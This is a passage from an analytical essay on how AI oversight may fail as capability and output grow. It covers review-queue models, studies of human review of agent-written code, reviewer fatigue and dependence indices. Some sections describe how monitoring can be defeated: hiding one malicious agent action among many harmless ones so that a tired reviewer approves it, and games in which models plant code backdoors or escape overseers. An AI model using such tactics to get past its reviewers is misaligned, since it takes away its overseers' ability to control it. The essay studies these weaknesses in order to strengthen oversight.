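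The third candidate is the breadth of permitted tasks, which people set more directly than the other two. Anthropic provided an example on November 30. Landymore reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait doesn't change the model's capability, but it temporarily excludes one kind of task. Breadth may also affect the cost of supervision more than capability does.

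People can give AI systems work that the systems cannot yet do well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A company that let today's models design its safety tests would raise the risk of failed oversight even if no new model appeared.

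Breadth is hard to count, however. There is no standard list of tasks, and any sensible total has to weight each task by the harm a mistake could do, because a simple count would treat drafting an email and changing a monitoring system's settings as equal. A manager can also widen permissions overnight, in which case breadth acts more like a shock than a slowly rising pressure.

### How fast the pressure rises

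Early warning requires a state variable that recovers ten times faster than the control parameter changes substantially. If a doubling counts as a substantial change, the state variable would have to recover within about 11 days when the control parameter is the time horizon, and within about 17 days when it is agent capacity. The institutions that would have to adapt need much longer. The table assumes that both growth rates stay constant, and its last three adjustment times are illustrative.

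| Adjustment | Time needed | Growth in time horizon | Growth in agent capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps improve later ones | 14 days | 9% | 6% |
| Anthropic's minimum delay to its next pretraining run | 6 weeks | 30% | 19% |
| Hiring and training a reviewer | 3 months | 78% | 46% |
| Retraining a department | 1 year | 10-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Passing a law | 2 years | 100-fold | 21-fold |

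Capability also rises in steps for users. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. An office that switched models would have seen that increase in a day.

When a control parameter changes quickly, warnings come late because the system lags behind it. In the fold equation dx/dt = m − x², the recovery rate is 2x, which equals 2√m only if x has time to settle. If m falls quickly, x stays above √m, so the recovery rate makes the threshold seem farther away than it is. When m falls steadily at speed ε, x is still about 0.73 · ε^(1/3) at the threshold, m = 0.

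Suppose m falls from 1 to 0 in 100 time units, which is 200 times the initial return time. The recovery rate at the threshold is still 0.31, so the slow-change formula would give an m of 0.025 instead of 0. If m falls from 1 to 0 in 10 time units, the recovery rate at the threshold is 0.68, about a third of its starting value, and the formula gives an m of 0.11. The rate then doesn't reach zero until m is −0.22. The lag also delays the collapse, which leaves some time to act. But people would have had a tenth as much time to collect readings, and once they noticed the danger, they would have to reverse a pressure that had already passed the threshold and was still changing.

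Whether AI capability changes this fast depends on the scale used to measure it, so Lewis's complaint applies here too. Suppose a threshold is ten doublings of the time horizon away, or three years at the current pace. If the stability of oversight depends on the number of doublings, the pressure on it rises evenly and covers half the distance to the threshold in 18 months. If it depends on the time horizon in hours, the pressure covers only 3% of the distance in those 18 months and half of it in the last 3.6 months. METR's data fit both descriptions equally well, because they measure what AI can do, not how oversight responds.

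### AI that improves AI

The other assumption is that the pressure comes from outside the system. Nutrients reach a lake whatever the state of its plants, but AI now helps to build AI. According to Newsroom America, an assessment METR published in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The evidence is difficult to check. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR (2026) had earlier examined one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods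 as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

In a second feedback loop, customers pay for useful AI, developers spend the revenue on computing power, and the added computing power lets them build better models and run more copies of them.

These loops do not turn capability into a good state variable, because its level has nothing to pull it back down. The pace of progress is more promising. Let g be the rate at which training methods improve, and take the limiting case in which AI does all the research. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to both the efficiency A of those methods and the available computing power, which grows at rate n. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so that a given effort produces growth in proportion to 1/A^β. The pace then follows

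dg/dt = g · (n − (β − 1) · g).

If β is greater than 1, progress settles at a resting pace of n/(β − 1), because a burst of progress uses up easy ideas faster than it adds research effort. With n = 1 per year, which means computing power grows 2.7-fold annually, the resting pace is 0.5 for β = 3, 2 for β = 1.5 and 10 for β = 1.1. At β = 1 there is no resting pace, and progress accelerates without limit. Yet small deviations from the resting pace shrink at the rate n for every β above 1, so recovery would not slow as β approached 1. In this model the warning would be the rising pace itself, which supports Kaplan's suggestion to track how much AI speeds up research.

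Capability can still serve as a control parameter in some studies, even when there is feedback. If it responds slowly to the condition of oversight, researchers can treat it as fixed during the weeks in which a backlog recovers. Extrapolating capability over years requires a model of the feedback loop. Pachocki's limits would deliberately add a loop of the opposite kind by preventing capability from increasing until monitoring improves.

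Whether the pressure is external also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A hospital that buys AI has practically no influence on what the next model can do, so capability is external to the hospital. But the hospital decides how much to use AI and for which tasks, and both the amount of use and the range of tasks may grow as staff come to rely on the tools. A study of hospitals could therefore use capability as its control parameter. In a study of the whole world, the developers, their customers and their AI researchers are all part of the system.

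## Human review capacity against the volume of AI output

Much of the pressure from rising AI capability lands on the people who check what AI produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates how much oversight an activity needs, how much people could provide and how much they actually provide, because managers sometimes skip reviews to save time or money. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, compares need with capacity in one inequality:

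V × L ≤ C.

V is the number of outputs that need accountable review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the review capacity, or the reviewer time available. The supervisory load is V × L. An office that receives 400 AI-drafted reports a week, each needing 15 minutes of review, has a weekly load of 100 hours, which 120 hours of reviewer time would cover. If the load exceeds capacity, reviewers have to leave some reports unread or read them all less carefully, and either way they catch a smaller share of the errors.

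Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, so nobody yet knows where a real institution's limit lies. L is especially hard to estimate. It includes working out what kind of statement the AI has made, judging it, and acting on the judgment, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. More accurate AI mainly shortens the judging, largely because people check less carefully when errors are rare.

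### Compound growth against linear growth

Suppose the load grows by a fraction g each year, while hiring adds the same number of hours each year, equal to a fraction h of the starting capacity. If s is the ratio of capacity to load at the start, the load catches up at the time t that satisfies

(1 + g)ᵗ = s · (1 + h·t).

The load on the left side doubles at regular intervals, while the capacity on the right takes longer to double each time. The load therefore eventually exceeds capacity, however large s and h are. At 30% growth a year, the load doubles every 2.6 years, so doubling capacity once delays the crossover by 2.6 years, or slightly more if hiring continues. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years.

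The office with 120 hours of weekly capacity and a load of 100 hours would be overloaded after about eight months if it hired nobody. Adding 24 hours of weekly capacity every year would postpone the overload to just under two years.

Naito concludes that institutions should slow the growth of the load instead of relying on more reviewers, and proposes capping the amount of work they accept for review. That is good advice for an institution with plenty of slack, but one close to its limit needs more reviewers first. For the office in the example, halving the growth rate to 15% would postpone overload only from eight months to sixteen, whereas doubling its staff would give it more than three years.

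The result also depends on the load compounding. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Naito also cites studies in which researchers who adopted language models wrote 24% to 89% more papers. These jumps don't establish a steady yearly growth rate. The argument also applies only to institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A company decides how many agents it runs, so its load can outgrow its reviewers only if its managers let it.

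Review capacity might compound too, and then the review load would overtake it only by growing faster. The number of human reviewers is unlikely to grow by 30% a year, but the number of AI reviewers could, if people can trust them.

### A queue close to its limit

Review delays build up before the load reaches capacity, because work arrives unevenly. Suppose a team can review an average of 10 items a day, and items arrive at random times. In the simplest queueing model, the average time in days from an item's arrival to the end of its review is 1 divided by the difference between daily capacity and average daily arrivals. That time is half a day with 8 arrivals a day, 2 days with 9.5, and 10 days with 9.9.

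The recovery rate k falls as well. For a arrivals a day, a textbook result gives k = (√10 − √a)².

| Arrivals a day | Share of capacity used | Mean time in the system | Mean number of items in the system | Return time 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 | 9 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 | 38 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 | 156 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 | 11 years |

This is critical slowing down, and it makes the backlog a candidate state variable. But this team's backlog recovers within five weeks only while the load is below about 90% of capacity. That is fast enough for a pressure that changes over a year. Closer to the limit, the backlog recovers too slowly to give a reliable warning. A queue that cleared 1,000 items a day would recover a hundred times faster at the same percentage of capacity, so a national patent office is a more promising place to look for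 a warning than a small team.

AI can make tasks wait longer even when it reduces the average time each one takes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models tasks that a person either does alone or reviews after an AI drafts them. In an illustrative example, a manual task takes an hour on average and an AI-drafted task takes 0.85 hours. The time for AI-drafted tasks varies far more, because errors the reviewer misses need long repairs later. When a task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait is 0.55 hours for manual work and 0.71 hours with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, at which point the manual team is close to its limit.

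### Why a full queue can empty again

If a team can review 10 items a day and 12 arrive, the backlog grows to about 200 after 100 days. If arrivals then fall to 8 a day, the team clears the backlog in about another 100 days, and the queue behaves as it did before. The queue has one stable state for each level of load below capacity, and no hysteresis. The slowing in the table therefore indicates congestion and isn't evidence of an approaching point of no return.

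This holds as long as nothing takes effect until a person approves it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats the actions that agents refer to human operators as such a queue and lists responses to overflow: add operators, change the referral rules, block a whole class of actions or refuse by default. Refusing by default slows work but keeps people in charge. If unreviewed outputs take effect instead, some may do irreversible harm.

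Other processes could prevent the return to a lower load. People may have come to depend on the output too much to cut it, or experienced reviewers may have left or lost their skill. The queue itself can also acquire a second state, because reviewers don't work at a constant speed. According to research summarised in *What's in a Queue?* (2026), workers usually speed up when busy but may tire and slow down under very high loads. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) finds that some queues whose service slows when they are crowded have two points of attraction.

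Suppose a team clears 10 items a day until its backlog reaches 50, and 8 a day above that. If 9 items arrive each day, a backlog of 40 tends to shrink and a backlog of 60 tends to grow. A bad week can push the backlog past 50, and it will then shrink only if arrivals fall below 8 a day. This is hysteresis, but managers can still reverse it if they can turn away enough work.

### When reviewers hurry

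Real reviewers often keep the queue short by checking less. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo this is a rational response, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. A reviewer checks a draft only if its estimated risk of error exceeds

π* = θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of the delay caused by an extra hour of review, κ measures how quickly review removes errors, and K is the loss from a missed one. In one example, riskier drafts become more common and congest the queue, and the threshold π* rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% risk of error would have received about half an hour of review before the change and would receive none after it.

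The backlog is misleading when reviewers hurry, because delays can shorten while each item gets less scrutiny. If arrivals double from 8 to 16 items a day and reviewers spend half as long on each, they can clear 20 a day instead of 10, and the mean time an item spends in the system falls from half a day to a quarter of a day.

The number of errors caught can mislead in the same way. If 5% of 1,000 outputs contain errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, they catch 40 and miss 10. If the volume doubles and the share caught falls to 40%, they still catch 40 but miss 60. To detect this change, an institution would have to plant known errors and record what share its reviewers find, which Naito recommends as a periodic audit. Time spent per item is easier to measure, and some evidence suggests that it matters. When promotions reduced the hours that patent examiners had for each application, the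 examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

### Supervision that erodes itself

A model by Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, makes failing supervision damage itself. The model measures supervision by how many kinds of behaviour it can tell apart, because reviewers can't stop what they can't distinguish. Let A be the variety of behaviour that the AI system shows and G the variety that its supervisors can distinguish, both in bits, so that 8 bits corresponds to about 256 kinds. In this notation their equation becomes

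dG/dt = I − [μ + γ·σ((A − G)/w)]·G.

I is the supervision that each year's investment adds. μ is the rate of ordinary decay as staff leave, standards drift and developers replace models. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as G falls below A, over a range set by w, and phases in an extra rate of erosion γ, so supervision erodes faster once it has fallen behind.

If the switch is sharp, G can settle at I/μ when that value is above A, and at I/(μ + γ) when that value is below A. With illustrative values of I = 2 bits a year, μ = 0.2 and γ = 0.3, G settles at 10 bits if supervision is intact and at 4 bits if it has failed. Both states are stable whenever A is between 4 and 10 bits. If A is 8 bits, a shock that pushes G below 8 causes it to fall to 4.

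When A is 8, investing more than 1.6 bits a year keeps supervision intact, but restoring it once it is lost takes more than 4 bits a year. Supervision can also be restored by restricting the AI system to fewer than 4 bits of behaviour, or about 15 kinds instead of 255. If the switch is gradual and the erosion is strong enough, the stable and unstable states meet at a fold bifurcation. Li and Lu's formula implies that, when w is a tenth of A, a γ half as large as μ is enough for this to happen.

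This comes closer to a point of no return than a full queue does, since an institution might have the resources for maintenance but not for restoration. It is unlikely to give early warning, though. With a sharp switch, small deviations from the intact state shrink at the rate μ right up to the threshold. In the example, the return time stays at five years, which is far too slow to track AI and gives no sign of the approaching collapse. With a gradual switch, recovery slows somewhat, but only when G is already close to A.

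Li and Lu have not calibrated the equation's parameters on any real organisation, and nobody has measured a deployed AI system against it. Their closest evidence is indirect. In two trials of scientific peer review, individual reviewers found 21% to 30% of the errors, so it would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss only 5%. Li and Lu then counted reviewers on 60 accepted changes in each of four large software projects, including Kubernetes and PyTorch, and found an average of about 1.3 per change. By their calculation, the projects are far past the point where supervision must collapse.

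Yet these projects have operated with this kind of review for years. Either the number of reviewers is a bad proxy for the quantity in the equation, or the equation does not describe these projects accurately. Automated tests also catch errors in software, and one missed bug rarely weakens the next review. The erosion term needs evidence more than any other part of the model, because G has only one stable state without that term.

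### Code review on GitHub

Records of human review are most plentiful in software. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer or an AI agent proposes a change as a pull request, which other people can discuss before someone merges it into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest, so a person took part in reviewing only 16% of the total.

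Much of this neglect comes from projects for which the dataset contained no human-written pull requests, where 74% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed. In projects for which it contained both kinds, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of each. So agents' work did not generally get less human attention than people's work in the same project, although a quarter of the human comments on it were instructions to an AI tool rather than comments on the code.

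More recently, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull requests of 2,860 projects up to February 2026 for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that had received no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests.

The dates explain most of the disagreement. Duma and colleagues used the AIDev dataset, which covers roughly the first seven months of 2025 and so ends about when the improvement began. They also included unmerged pull requests and projects with no human-written pull requests in the dataset, while Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests in projects that had both human-written and agent-written ones. Both studies found that a large share of agents' code went unchecked in mid-2025.

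The 12% looks less reassuring given who did the checking. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, averaged over projects and the whole period, the only person involved was the one who had started the agent. Authors reviewed their own code in 21.5% of human-written pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the person who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent counts as a tool.

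Reviews may also have become shallower. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in the AIDev data. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median delay before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

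Yu and colleagues think habit and growing workload are the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the quality of the code. The agents received updates during 2025. If those updates improved the code, it was reasonable for reviewers to approve it more often, and they may have commented less for the same reason.

This result and that of Agarwal and colleagues can both be true, although they describe the two as opposites. One concerns how many pull requests people look at, and the other how closely they look. If capacity is fixed, reviewers can cover more pull requests only by spending less time on each. The work each one requires doesn't seem to be shrinking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

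Software projects resist when the review load rises. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers said they were more likely to postpone or reject an AI-written pull request if it arrived without a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for it. These demands return part of the work to the contributor. Together with the fall in unreviewed code after mid-2025, they suggest that a restoring force exists, one of the four tests for a state variable. They also count against applying Li and Lu's erosion to code review so far, at least for coverage, though nobody has shown a similar recovery in the depth of review.

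### A reviewer who tires

So far C has been a fixed number of hours, but an hour of review is less effective when the reviewer is tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a guard program that decides which of an AI agent's actions to refer to a person. Of the 125 test actions, which were weighted towards difficult cases, 83 were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or outright blocking. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

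If the guard refers too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it refers too much, the exhausted reviewer approves them.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

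An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If a guard refers 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard refers only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, and no human reviewers took part. Turan acknowledges this and claims only the general shape of the result. The simulated reviewer also never rests. Real people recover overnight, so fatigue alone would make oversight fail during a busy day and work again the next morning. The failure becomes more serious if the load is too high for reviewers to rest, or if one approval by a tired reviewer has permanent effects.

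In the inequality V × L ≤ C, C can fall as V rises. An organisation that responds to each new danger by referring more actions to the same people may reduce its real capacity without any change in its staffing records.

### Reviewing with AI

AI reviewers are the obvious way to make review capacity grow as fast as AI output. Li and Lu assume that a given investment yields a fixed amount of supervision. They leave open what would happen if better AI kept raising that amount, in which case supervision might keep pace indefinitely.

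Naito objects that an AI reviewer can be wrong and must itself be checked, so a person who signs off on its verdicts without checking them is certifying work that nobody accountable has reviewed. Checking every verdict would use up all the time saved, but checking a random sample takes much less time. If people examine about 300 randomly chosen outputs that the AI reviewer has passed and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed outputs contain an error. That sample is large enough whether the AI reviewer has passed ten thousand outputs or ten million.

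But a 1% error rate across ten million outputs still means 100,000 errors. Naito argues that where errors can cause severe harm, the relevant measure is the absolute number of serious failures. To keep that number constant while the volume grows tenfold, people would have to show that the error rate had fallen from 1% to 0.1%, which takes a sample of about 3,000. The human work then grows in proportion to the volume again. AI review therefore relieves the constraint much more where society tolerates a fixed rate of error, as with typos, than where it tolerates only a fixed number of disasters.

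Sampling also assumes that the people who check the sample can recognise an error when they see one. If the AI is more capable than its overseers, they may not. Researchers have proposed a chain of overseers for this case, in which a trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work by having language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the weaker player's chance of winning is

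p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

A rating gap of 400 points gives the weaker player a 9% chance of winning. But a model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating, so a game can favour the overseer. In a chain of overseers, every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. Adding overseers helps only up to a point, and only if the overseer's task is the easier one.

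For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate the chance of success with nested oversight in each game:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
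| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

All four figures fall further when the systems under oversight are stronger. Debate did best because judges improved with general ability while debaters' success at misleading them stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because they wrote more working backdoors, though they hid them no better.

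The players included older models such as GPT-4o, and the games leave out most of what real oversight involves, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's AI reviewers would perform. The differences between games are more informative. They mean that review capacity can't be expressed as a single number of AI reviewers or hours, because the same AI reviewer might keep up with stronger systems when judging an argument between them but fall behind when searching their code for sabotage.

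## How to measure society's dependence on AI

Managers can clear an overloaded review queue by accepting less work from AI, unless the people who use that work can no longer do without it. Societal dependence is the loss people would suffer if AI were withdrawn, even after using whatever substitutes they had. Most published figures are counts of users, which are a poor measure of that loss. If every doctor in a hospital used AI only to tidy up emails, withdrawing it would do little harm to the hospital's work.

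### Adoption, integration and substitutability

Dependence has three parts. Adoption is the share of people or organisations that use AI for an activity. Integration is how much of the activity runs through AI and how much of the surrounding process people would have to redesign to remove the AI. Substitutability covers what could replace the AI, how fast and at what cost.

A simple index combines them:

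D(T) = Σ wᵢ · aᵢ · nᵢ(T).

Here wᵢ is the importance of activity i, with the weights adding to 1, and aᵢ is the share of the activity done through AI. nᵢ(T) is the share of that AI work that nothing could replace within time T at an acceptable cost. D ranges from 0, when AI could disappear without loss, to 1.

Across many organisations, aᵢ combines adoption with the amount of integration. If a quarter of hospitals use AI to read scans, and each of those puts 40% of its scans through AI, then aᵢ is 10%, assuming all the hospitals are the same size. Tight integration mostly raises n, because redesigning a process takes time.

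The factors multiply, so none can substitute for the others. With 25% adoption, 40% of the work going through AI and half of that work irreplaceable, an activity contributes 5% of its weight. If the second and third figures double, it contributes 20%, but an adoption survey would show no change.

### An illustration with two hospitals

Two hypothetical hospitals use AI in every department, so adoption is 100% in both. At hospital A, staff still do much of the work themselves and keep manual procedures ready. Hospital B has redesigned its work around AI and employs few people who could do the work without it. The values below are illustrative and assume that all AI disappears, with T set at 24 hours.

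| Activity | Weight | A: share done through AI | A: share irreplaceable | B: share done through AI | B: share irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | 0.4 | 30% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Checking drug orders | 0.3 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.2 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Scheduling | 0.1 | 60% | 20% | 90% | 50% |

The index is 0.055 for hospital A and 0.51 for hospital B, about nine times as high. Most of the difference comes from hospital B's lack of substitutes. If hospital B had hospital A's substitutes but kept its own level of integration, it would score 0.10.

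The result also depends on T. If temporary staff could bring all of hospital B's irreplaceable shares down to 20% within three months, its index for that period would be 0.18. The result also depends on whether one supplier or all AI disappears. If hospital B had a second AI supplier that could take over within hours, its dependence on the first supplier would be close to zero, but its dependence on AI would still be 0.51. The second supplier would protect the hospital well if the first went bankrupt, but not if people had to switch off AI in general.

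A measure that adds up activities has to account for how they depend on one another. If nobody can operate until someone has read the scan, the weight for reading scans has to include the operations. The measure also has to account for substitutes that could run out when everyone needs them at once. If ten hospitals each plan to call the same staffing agency, and it has enough people for two of them, each hospital would report that it was fully covered. But if all ten lost AI at the same time, eight would have no help. A national index therefore can't simply average organisations' own reports.

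### How many organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied, 24.6% of businesses used AI in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. In health care, the share rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the latest six surveys and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI.

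In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. These figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, as reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites two alongside the Census figures. In September 2026, 55.9% of the US businesses in the payment records of Ramp, a financial services company, paid for an AI product. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations regularly used AI. The Census and Eurostat figures are the better starting point for a national index, because Ramp's figure covers only businesses in its own records and 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with more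 than $1 billion in revenue.

Even the official US series on business use of AI has breaks, because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Willison notes that the figure for the largest businesses rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026, and the new wording probably explains much of that jump. On October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI". Anyone who uses the series needs a new baseline at each change.

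Managers who answer surveys on behalf of a whole business may not know how their staff use AI. Glean's *AI Index* survey found that, among workers who said AI improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 54% used unapproved tools or broke the rules for approved ones, and 36% hid how much AI was helping them. Glean sells workplace AI and has a reason to publicise such findings, but informal use on anything like this scale would make business surveys underestimate AI use.

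Researchers can detect some of this use by surveying individuals. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Census figures with one such survey, the Real-Time Population Survey. But people can't report AI they don't know about, such as a feature inside their accounting software. Payment records don't show this AI either if it comes with an ordinary subscription.

Business surveys also don't cover personal use. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which covered Claude's chat product and the related tool Cowork, personal matters made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. A household's dependence is harder to assess than a hospital's. Few people would be harmed by losing AI recipes, but some may have no other source of medical advice at five in the morning.

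### How much of the work goes through AI

Most businesses that use AI have so far given it a limited role. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) draws on a special Census survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, when 18% of firms used AI. Among those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

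*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

In early 2026, most of these firms could probably have given up AI with little or no loss. But the loss from withdrawing AI can be much larger than the gain from adopting it. A firm that replaces a manual process with an AI process that is 5% cheaper gains 5%. If it then dismantles the manual process, it loses the whole activity if the AI is withdrawn. Productivity figures measure the gain, so they can stay flat while dependence rises.

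There are signs of this kind of reorganisation. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic's customers are not typical businesses, but a firm that stops hiring people for a task will later have fewer people who could take it back. (Whether the remaining staff keep their skills is a separate problem.)

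The Anthropic Economic Index measures more closely how people hand work over to AI. It counts a conversation as automation if the user gives Claude a task and at most asks for corrections. Otherwise it counts the conversation as augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on the task together. In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that about 49% of jobs had seen at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. Between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation rose slightly in the chat product. Automation fell sharply in traffic from programs that call Claude directly, but that traffic also shifted towards coding, which makes the fall hard to interpret.

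In the June report, how much people delegated to Claude varied with the product they used. Producing a blog post or article in chat or Cowork typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the typical session in Claude Code, a programming tool, had a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher across all outputs. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Integration can therefore deepen when an office changes its software, even if the same people keep doing the same jobs.

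These data cover only one company's users and leave out requests that reach Claude through other companies' platforms. They also don't show what would happen without Claude. For example, an office might automate all its translations but could still send them to a human agency the same afternoon.

Anthropic is an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An employer at that level of integration would have to find out what work its agents were doing before its staff could take it back.

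### What could replace a supplier

Financial regulators have done the most to define substitutability. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets them supervise technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. Under a rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 5 Degree of substitutability*, they calculate the share of financial firms for which no other supplier has the capacity to provide the same service. This share is close to the index's n for the withdrawal of one supplier. The European Commission also includes the cost of moving data and workloads elsewhere.

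British law covers different parts of the index. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* (2024), ministers must consider how much a supplier's services matter to essential activities (importance) and how many firms use them, and of what types (adoption). Neither criterion covers whether firms could switch suppliers, though ministers may still consider this when they judge the threat to financial stability.

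EU and UK regulators began with the companies that rent out computing power. The EU's first list, from November 2025, names 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). In July 2026, the UK designated those three and Oracle, but no specialist AI developer. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had urged the government to include AI suppliers (FIN, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). On December 2, officials at a meeting in Paris signalled that DORA could also apply to AI developers (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026).

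Starting with cloud companies makes sense because rival AI products can depend on the same one. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and a market split equally among four AI suppliers scores 0.25. If three of the four run on the same company's servers and the fourth on another's, the score for the servers is 0.75² + 0.25², or about 0.63. If the shared servers failed, a bank that switched from one of those three suppliers to another would gain nothing. Similar models might also fail together for reasons unrelated to their servers.

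Relying on a few AI suppliers can expose financial firms to the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to European Central Bank research published in November 2026 and reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Failures at suppliers are common enough for this to matter. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026).

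Market shares are a poor measure of how hard it is to switch. Changing the model that a program calls may take minutes, but people then have to recheck everything they had tuned to the old one. The best evidence would come from firms that time their own switches and from real outages. Regulators also work slowly. In 2017, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers, and oversight of the first four companies started nine years later.

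### How dependence can remove the way back

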